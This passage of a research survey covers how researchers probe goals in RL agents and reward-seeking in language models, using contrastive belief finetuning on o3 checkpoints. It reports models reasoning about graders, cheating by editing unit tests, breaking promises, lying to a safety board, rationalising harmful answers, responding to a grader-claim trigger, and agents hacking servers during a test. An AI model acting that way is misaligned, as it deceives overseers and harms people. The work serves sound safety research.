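Besides the part that chooses actions, the agent's network has a *critic*, which estimates the value of each situation and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and dropped once the agent had gone through. The agent, however, kept going right, so inferring its goal from the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour, even though the critic guided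 training. Neither the critic's estimates nor the agent's actions were directed at the coin.

### A wrong goal or a memorised route

In these experiments, the researchers had to guess which goals the agent might have learned and then build levels where those goals would lead to different behavior. They also had to rule out that the agent was just repeating a route without a goal. To test for this, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices.

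The test used paths through a 20-by-20 grid with walls. Some came from a policy that always took the shortest route to the place where the goal used to be. Others came from a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random until it reached that route. The method gave the first policy a probability of more than 99.9% of being an agent, and the second a probability of about 7%. It therefore classified a habit correctly, at least in this simple case.

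The method needed a list of possible goals, which here was every open square in the grid plus the goal's current position. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to say beforehand which goals are likely. They applied the method only to the artificial paths, not to the CoinRun agent. An agent that runs right by habit and jumps over whatever is in front of it would behave much like one that pursues the right-hand end of the level, so looking inside the network is a natural next step.

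### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

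Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps. The mouse seems more attracted to cheese that is close in a straight line, whereas an optimal mouse would respond only to the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls.

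The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers (called activations) laid out like a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with cheese in different places. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was.

This alone doesn't make the channels part of a goal, because a mouse that ran away from cheese would need the same map, and a network can carry information that it never uses. So Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

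If the channels carried only the location of the cheese, the second figure should have been zero. Mini and colleagues got a weaker result in another test, which measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over all the squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| the 11 that track cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
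| 11 others at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the 11 channels and not for the others, as expected. But most of the effect remains when the location is the same, so these channels probably carry other information too.

### Redirecting the mouse

In the most direct test, Mini and colleagues edited the map by setting an activation in one channel to a large positive value, as if there were cheese at that spot. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations.

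To measure how reliably these edits steered the mouse, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and aimed the mouse at each open square in turn. For each square, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to it. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.695 per move, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it might still arrive after some detours. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways that the researchers didn't find.

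The mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner also interfered with the edits, which worked worst for squares far from the route there. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

They also tried to change how strongly each goal attracted the mouse. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the activations as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it usually worked like hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a certain spot, not how strongly cheese attracts the mouse. Adding a similar vector for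 the top-right corner strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting it didn't weaken that pull. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects.

Mini and colleagues had to name a goal before they could search for it. They looked for channels that tracked the cheese's location because they knew the mouse had been rewarded for reaching the cheese, and they knew about the corner from the training mazes. If the mouse had also been attracted to long corridors, they could easily have missed that attraction.

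Editing the cheese map would have had no effect on a mouse that always turned left at a fork, so the method would correctly have found no cheese-seeking. But a mouse with a reflex to move towards nearby cheese would pass all of these tests. The tests show that the location of the cheese affects where the mouse goes, but they don't show that the mouse compares routes. That is enough for some purposes, because editing an activation can stand in for a goal input in a network that has none, though not very reliably.

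### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, is hard to play well without planning ahead. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary model-free algorithm to train a network to play the game. The network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move, but it has no built-in world model or planning procedure.

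Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They decided beforehand what such a plan might consist of, and looked for two things for each square of the board, namely the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never".

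To look for these, they used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from a weighted sum of activations. Each probe received only the 32 activations in one layer that correspond to its square. These probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

A successful probe doesn't prove that a network plans, because habits also make future actions predictable. If a robot always turns left at a rug, a probe may well be able to predict the turn from the robot's activations, even though the robot never evaluated going right. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the network was computing a plan.

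When the agent was forced to stand still for the first five moves of a level, it had 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over these rounds, although nothing on the board had changed. In some levels, the decoded plan first showed a box taking an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. The agent seemed to build several plans at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. During training, the probes became accurate at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra computation.

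Finally, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes.

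| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied a lot from one set of random vectors to another, but the difference was large in most cases. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed along the rest of the route, in squares they hadn't edited. This suggests that the edits did more than push the agent in the right direction at the fork and leave it to finish the level from there.

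### How the network builds a plan

The strongest evidence that something is a plan, and not just correlated with future moves, would be finding the mechanism that constructs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of this mechanism in another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels and read the plan without probes. In some channels, for example, a high activation at a square means a box there will later move right.

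Researchers classified 59 of the network's channels as carrying the paths of the agent or the boxes. When they erased what these channels remembered from one move to the next, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

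Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing the channels according to their labels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than edits based on probes (82.5%). Editing the agent channels worked only 53.2% of the time, mainly because those channels don't affect the agent's choice while it is pushing a box.

Suppose a box has to go four squares to the right to reach its target. The network builds the path roughly as follows:

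1. Filters that respond to the picture of the board activate the "right" channel next to the box and next to the target.
2. Other filters copy this activation from square to square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two pieces meet.
3. If there is a wall in between, it produces negative values. The same filters spread these back along the path and erase its last few steps.
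4. Weaker filters pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They allow the path to turn when it can't go straight on.
5. If two paths conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

The filters in step 2 encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a world model, and the network clearly uses this information. Theorems on recovering a world model from a policy can show that a competent agent contains such information, but not that the agent uses it.

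Taufeeque and colleagues also used their findings to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long paths tended to fade. When they made the path-extending filters 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar channels and filters in four other networks trained in the same way.

Neither study required naming a reward function, but both required knowledge of the game. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels after looking at them, but they could recognise a path only because they knew what boxes and targets were, and they left 21 channels unlabelled. A network with an unintended goal, such as pushing boxes into corners, might have much the same path channels, but the paths would end in different places.

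If the policy were made of habits, probes might still predict its moves. But we wouldn't expect extra computation to improve the predictions, and the network would have no filters that extend and erase paths. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man. We still don't know whether an arbitrary network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

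### A language model in a grid

Language models are much larger, and nobody has traced a plan through one in this much detail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The prompt specified the goal, so this is a goal-conditioned policy, but the same question applies about what it represents internally.

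The researchers first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. It moved optimally 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to depend on biases such as a tendency to go right.

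The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. In some grids, it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. This behaviour resembles that of the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever, but a weak goal of collecting keys would also explain it.

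They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got 39% of the squares right, while a small neural network got 76%. The reconstructions usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls. After the model wrote out its reasoning, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

By contrast, a probe predicted the model's next move more accurately after the reasoning (66.5% of the time) than before it (41.5%). For sequences of five or more moves, however, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, with 7.3% of five-move sequences predicted exactly from them. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations from the overall layout and route towards the next move.

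Random guessing would predict five moves correctly only 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline. An agent crossing a grid often moves in the same direction several times, so a probe that had learned only this pattern would also beat random guessing. The researchers found that larger probes weren't consistently better, which makes it less likely that the probes were solving the grids themselves.

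The reconstructed grids can also help distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of purpose, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the grid as the model represents it. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were right on the reconstructed grid. This figure is hard to interpret, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in a fairly open grid, so a small error in the goal's reconstructed position can easily make a wrong move look right. In the densest mazes, where only one direction is ever right, the figure was 37%. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one in nearly every setting.

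The main gap is in the causal evidence. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The probes may therefore have found information that the model carries but does not use. The Sokoban experiments largely ruled out this possibility for the network they studied.

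### Predicting the goal from the training history

All of these studies examined a finished network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from an agent's training what it would pursue in new situations. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Twelve agents learned to find only one object, and the others then learned to find a second. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each object first.

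The agents had never had to choose between objects, so they could have behaved erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the agent as Boltzmann-rational, with the scores as values and β = 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so most preferences were consistent.

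Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem, also using networks that learn from images, so neither result should be taken as a general rule. Agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first object after they had learned to find the second.

To explain this, Brown and Young model each agent with one number for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and training on an object raises those numbers until its value reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, suppose the level is 4, all the numbers start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises "red" to 2 and "cross" to 2. If the next object is a red diamond, its value is already 2 because it is red, so training adds only 2 more, raising "red" to 3 and "diamond" to 1.

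The diamond shape now has a lower value than if the agent had trained only on red diamonds, because the colour already accounted for part of the reward. The red cross has a value of 5 and the red diamond has a value of 4, so this agent would choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only the diamond. In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect the value of another.

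Brown and Young fitted the full model, which has 57 constants shared by all agents, to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When they fitted the constants only to agents that had learned one object, the model predicted the preferences of agents that had learned two. It did better than a version that used only the last stage of training. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. The experiments used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

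This method doesn't require guessing which object an agent prefers, but someone has to list the possible objects and their features, and such a list would not include the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right. The method also looks only at behaviour, so it shares some weaknesses of behavioural measures of goal-directedness. For example, an agent that always follows the left-hand wall would reach whichever object it came across first, so its scores would show hardly any preference. An agent with a reflex to approach anything red would have perfectly consistent scores.

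### Steering a network without looking for a goal

Researchers can also study how a network controls movement without asking what the movement is for. Li, Peng and colleagues took this approach in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), drawing on experiments in which neuroscientists stimulate parts of a monkey's motor cortex and watch which movements follow.

One method runs a trained policy for a few episodes and records the activation of every unit in the network, along with measurements of movement such as speed and turning rate. It then splits each recording into short windows and calculates how strongly each frequency is present. For each type of movement, it picks the unit whose frequencies match best. If a robot's turning rate swings back and forth twice a second, for example, the method looks for a unit whose activation does the same. The timing of the two signals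 shows whether a positive activation increases or decreases the movement. Someone can then steer the robot by setting the unit's activation by hand.

Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had trained in light traffic. In heavier traffic with obstacles, the car reached its destination 75% of the time. This rose to 95% when a person could press keys that activated the chosen units, and the person stepped in for an average of fewer than three time steps per trip. A four-legged robot that couldn't see and had trained only to walk forwards got more than twice as far through a field of obstacles with a person's help. A two-legged robot that had trained only to move forwards could crouch, jump and do a backflip when someone activated the right combination of units.

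Another test compared the method directly with a goal input. The researchers used a robot trained to follow a heading given as an input, but fixed that input at zero and set the unit for turning instead. The robot followed the target heading about as precisely as with the normal input.

This method doesn't require the policy to have a goal, or anyone to guess one. The researchers only have to name the movements they want to control, and the person controlling the agent chooses where it goes. The method could produce a list of units and the movements they cause for a policy made of habits as well as for a planner. It would find the CoinRun agent's unit for running right, if it has one, but wouldn't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin, the wall or nothing.

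The method assumes that a single unit can control each type of movement, which may not be true of every network. Li and colleagues tested it only on continuous movement, with networks that receive a list of measurements rather than an image. They also warn that it doesn't guarantee safety if the person and the policy work against each other.

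## Tests of reward-seeking in language models

Developers train a language model on many tasks, with a different reward for each kind. Code has to pass unit tests (small programs that check other programs), a maths answer has to match the correct one, and another model may score an essay. No single reward describes what the model learned to do. A language model has also read a lot about machine learning, so unlike a maze-solving mouse, it can represent that it is being graded. It might therefore aim for a good grade, whatever the task.

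### What training on many rewards could produce

In a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued against assuming that systems trained with reinforcement learning will want reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. This shapes a system's habits and drives without necessarily making it want reward. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might drive to dirty floors but have no representation of its dust sensor.

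In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat training as a process of selection. They compare motives by the behaviour each would cause in training. Motives that cause high-scoring behaviour gain influence over what the model does, and the others lose it. Several very different motives do well by this standard:

- A reward-seeker scores well because a high score is its aim.
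- A *schemer* has some other long-term aim, and scores well to keep its influence, because developers are likely to retrain or discard a model that scores badly.
- A mixture of narrower drives, such as a liking for passing tests and for tidy code, can score equally well if the drives together produce the rewarded behaviour in every training task.

Selection doesn't favor one motive over another if both get the same score. Which motive the network learns then depends on other things, such as which is easiest to learn. This is compatible with Turner's view, since he denies only that reward automatically becomes the target.

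Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), the Redwood Research post, widens the first category by treating reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that aim at something closely tied to being selected. These include seeking a high reward for the episode and seeking a high return after each action. Which motive does best depends on how training assigns credit, so a method like MONA, which scores single steps, would favour a different one.

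Reward-seeking may also grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader checks helps in nearly all tasks, while a habit such as adding error messages helps in only some. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose and test this hypothesis in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They use "reward-seeking" to mean acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they treat it as a matter of degree. The grader can be the scoring process in training, an evaluation script, or a monitor that watches the model after release, whereas most earlier uses of the term covered only training. They also treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of situation. A model might think about graders when it writes code, because much of its training looked like that, but not when it chats.

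### Reasoning about graders during training

OpenAI's model o3 writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of this reasoning by Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They used *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable.

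In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to falsify a log, and it reasoned about whether the scoring was based on certain keywords.

This kind of reasoning became more common during training. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tests. It never made this remark in tests of engineering ability, but the broader category of metagaming increased there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the scenario with the log, metagaming rose steadily while the chains of thought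 stayed about the same length. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one version of a test, the model answered questions after learning that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In another version, a score below the threshold would block deployment. This reasoning increased a lot over training in the first version but not in the second.

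A model can work out what a grader rewards and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it considered more and more possibilities about what was rewarded, but its rate of lying ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of a generally malicious character, and the model rarely succeeded at reward hacking in training.

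Later training had mixed effects. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or not to mention the grader. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed (62.1% to 58.3%), and in the test with the deployment threshold it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

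Critics have objected to the concept of metagaming itself, because someone writes every prompt for a reason and any capable reader will wonder what it was. They say it isn't obvious where the "scenario" stops, or why it would be better for a model not to think about who is asking. This seems right as a criticism of the definition, and defenders of OpenAI's study accept that the definition needs work. They reply that the examples still have something in common, because the model has a task and reasons about monitors and rewards that aren't mentioned in it. The study also describes metagaming as harmless in itself. It matters more whether beliefs about graders change what a model does, and counting remarks doesn't measure that.

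### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers can change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The experiment that spoiled the rats' sucrose pellets used the same logic.

The obvious way to change a model's beliefs is through the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a test of this kind on a late checkpoint of o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

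A model may not believe what it reads in a prompt, or may recognise that it is being tested. One model decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the user. Another thought the grader's stated preference was a trap.

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model by further training, a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. They used a language model to generate thousands of articles, memos, textbook passages and transcripts from an imaginary world where graders prefer, say, one style of code. They then trained the model being tested to predict this text, as in ordinary pre-training. The documents cover only what graders reward and never show an AI acting on it, because otherwise the model could imitate that AI.

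Most of the tests concern three choices of style in Python: whether to build a list with a compact expression called a *comprehension* or with a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop. None of these choices has a right answer, so the model has little reason besides reward to change its style.

### Why two opposite beliefs are needed

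In early experiments, the researchers instilled one preference at a time, which didn't work. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law requires comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could likewise infer that users like whatever graders like, and so follow the grader's preference without caring about graders.

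The solution was to have the grader disagree with someone. Each model learns from two sets of documents of equal size, one in which the grader prefers comprehensions and one in which users prefer loops. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

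If a model writes comprehensions 80% of the time under the first pair of beliefs and 30% under the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model's choices favour users instead, the gap is negative. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented European law as a control, which a model has no particular reason to follow. They also compared users, OpenAI's leadership and the law with one another.

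Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in *log-odds*, because percentage points are a poor unit when a model already writes comprehensions nearly all the time. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Rises from 50% to 75% and from 90% to 96.4% both triple the odds, so they count as equally large.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. One learned to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed a large gap in favour of the group it had learned to please. When graders were compared with users, the grader-pleasing version's gap for comprehensions was 81 points.

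On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users hadn't worked very well. The gap did move towards users compared with the original model. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the sign of a single gap is less reliable than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

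### Results during the training of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. The researchers trained 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets placed the code in a morally difficult situation, such as one where the model could disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

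On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first checkpoint and the last, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The estimated probability of an increase was over 99.9% in all three cases. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If training had only made the model more responsive to anything it reads about authorities, those gaps should have grown too.

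The results varied by task. The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the probability that it had grown was only 17%. The researchers don't know why. The dilemmas may lead the model to reason less about graders, or the model may not have recalled the documents while answering them.

Choosing quotation marks to suit a grader is harmless. In another experiment, the documents were about whether an AI should complete a task at any cost or admit that it couldn't. The model then had to finish a coding task with a tool it had just promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

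| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise differed between the two beliefs by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and nearly 70 at the late one. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. In some chains of thought, the late model recalled both preferences and wrote that it would follow the grader's. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

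The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before seeing the documents as it did in the 87% condition. So most of the effect came from the other belief, that graders reward honesty, which made the model much more honest. Its honesty depended on what it thought would score well, and it was honest in that condition even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. The documents described situations much like the test, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in an unfamiliar setting. But they described the wishes of both authorities, so the similarity doesn't explain why the late model sided with the grader.

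### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, mostly by editing the unit test files. If the cheating were only a habit, such as skipping difficult tests, it shouldn't affect a model's choice between loops and comprehensions.

On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions in the grader's favour was 86 points in the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned cheating, so these models seem to have learned something broader than a few tricks. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5. That agreement is mild evidence for the method, but it rests on only two models.

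The original gpt-oss-120b, a published model, has a gap of 33 points, which suggests that reward-seeking doesn't always disappear before release. The results for the o3 checkpoints left this uncertain because those checkpoints had no safety training.

### Other explanations for the growing gap

A later checkpoint might use the documents more because it remembers them better. This would confuse purpose with skill, the problem that Everitt and colleagues tried to solve. When asked directly, all four o3 checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while working. In the ten morally difficult sets of tasks, about 1% of the longest chains of thought mentioned the documents at the first checkpoint and 11% at the last.

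Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and got none wrong. The grader's gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each opponent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, at the first checkpoint, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the samples from any of those ten sets and none from several. The filter also doesn't distinguish a chain of thought that recalls what the grader wants from one that recalls what users want.

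The evidence supports other explanations less well. The gap also grew among samples with similar amounts of reasoning and when measured in percentage points. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did for every authority, so the documents about graders had not become relatively more convincing to it. A model that is better at programming may simply associate code more strongly with graders than with users or executives. The researchers suggest testing this by having the grader disagree with Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. The results on honesty make this explanation less likely, because the model changed more than its style in those tests.

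Training also adds some noise, and the researchers usually trained one model per condition. When they trained a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents, its final rates of comprehensions were within 4 points of one another. The samples shared over 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be much larger to explain a gap of 78 points. All the evidence for an increase over training comes from one run of one model.

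### Habits that refer to graders

Some critics accept these results but doubt that reward-seeking explains how released models behave day to day. A coding assistant may claim success when it has failed, and keep doing so after the user has made clear that this pleases no one. If the assistant were trying to satisfy someone, this information should have changed its behaviour, so the behaviour looks more like a habit, as in the overtrained rats.

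Defenders of the reward-seeking account reply that the models in the July experiment did adapt, whereas a fixed habit of writing loops would have persisted after the change in belief. Both sides could be right. The experiment covers coding tasks and a few tests of honesty, while the complaint is about ordinary use, and the same model could have fixed habits in one setting and adapt to a grader in another.

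The results also don't clearly separate the three kinds of motive that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. They are evidence against a mixture of drives in which none refers to graders. But a mixture could include a drive to please graders when writing code and different drives that dominate in other settings.

The results also don't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. While a grader is present, both kinds of model have a reason to do what it rewards, so both have a large gap. Instilling the belief that the grader's approval has no further consequences might separate the two, if the model accepted it. A model that wants approval for its own sake would still try to please the grader, while a schemer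 would have no reason to.

This affects how developers should respond to a large gap. If a model only seeks high scores, its developers can influence it as long as they control the scores, although it may exploit their mistakes. A schemer may follow the same instructions for years and then stop. It is unclear how even a score-seeking model would act where nothing is grading it.

### Rewarding misbehaviour in a model with a character

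Many developers train a model to have a particular character, often described in a document they call a constitution. If a model has learned rules against cheating and causing harm, those rules might prevent it from learning to please a bad grader. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They successfully trained the model on five rules, including never to game an evaluation and to avoid harm. Two others, a preference for certain cheeses and a preference for America, were included mainly to make it easy to check that the training had worked, because the original model had neither preference.

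Then they rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, the models got a reward for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was written as a maths problem. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a character reached 60% after 60 steps, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original.

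However, the models with a character still had their rules and had learned to argue around them. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

In another experiment, the models trained on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. On tasks that no honest program could pass, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Two models with a character also learned to cheat, at average rates of 52% and 13%, though results varied so much between repeats that the difference may be due to chance. On written tasks unlike the ones in training, they cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. The character therefore had some effect, mostly on behaviour other than the cheating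 that earned reward.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained the original gpt-oss-20b, without the character training, on harmful requests. They added an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders, who gave low scores to cautious answers. The training rewarded harmful answers only when the request had this opening. At first, the model gave no harmful answers, with or without the opening. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of new harmful requests with the opening and under 1% of those without it.

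In 94% of the harmful answers, the model cited the grader's wishes in its reasoning as a reason to comply. Training had rewarded the model for responding to the opening paragraph about the grader, so this shows that a claim about a grader can become a trigger for harmful behaviour. It doesn't show that the model was already seeking reward by pleasing graders before training. The claim wasn't enough by itself, since the model gave no harmful answers at the start. A paraphrase that avoided the original wording also worked to some extent, and openings in which the user denied being a grader worked less well, so the model had learned to respond at least partly to the paragraph's meaning. There was only one training run, and partway through it the model also answered up to a third of the requests without the opening.

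The July experiment is better evidence about motives because its documents changed what the model believed about graders without rewarding it for acting on that belief.

Some evidence also comes from outside planned experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

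### What a gap of zero would mean

Researchers can use contrastive beliefs to test for any motive they can write documents about. They don't need a model that takes a goal as input, a reward function, or a map of the model's network. But the model must be able to learn beliefs from text, so the method can't be used on the maze-solving mouse or the robot vacuum cleaner.

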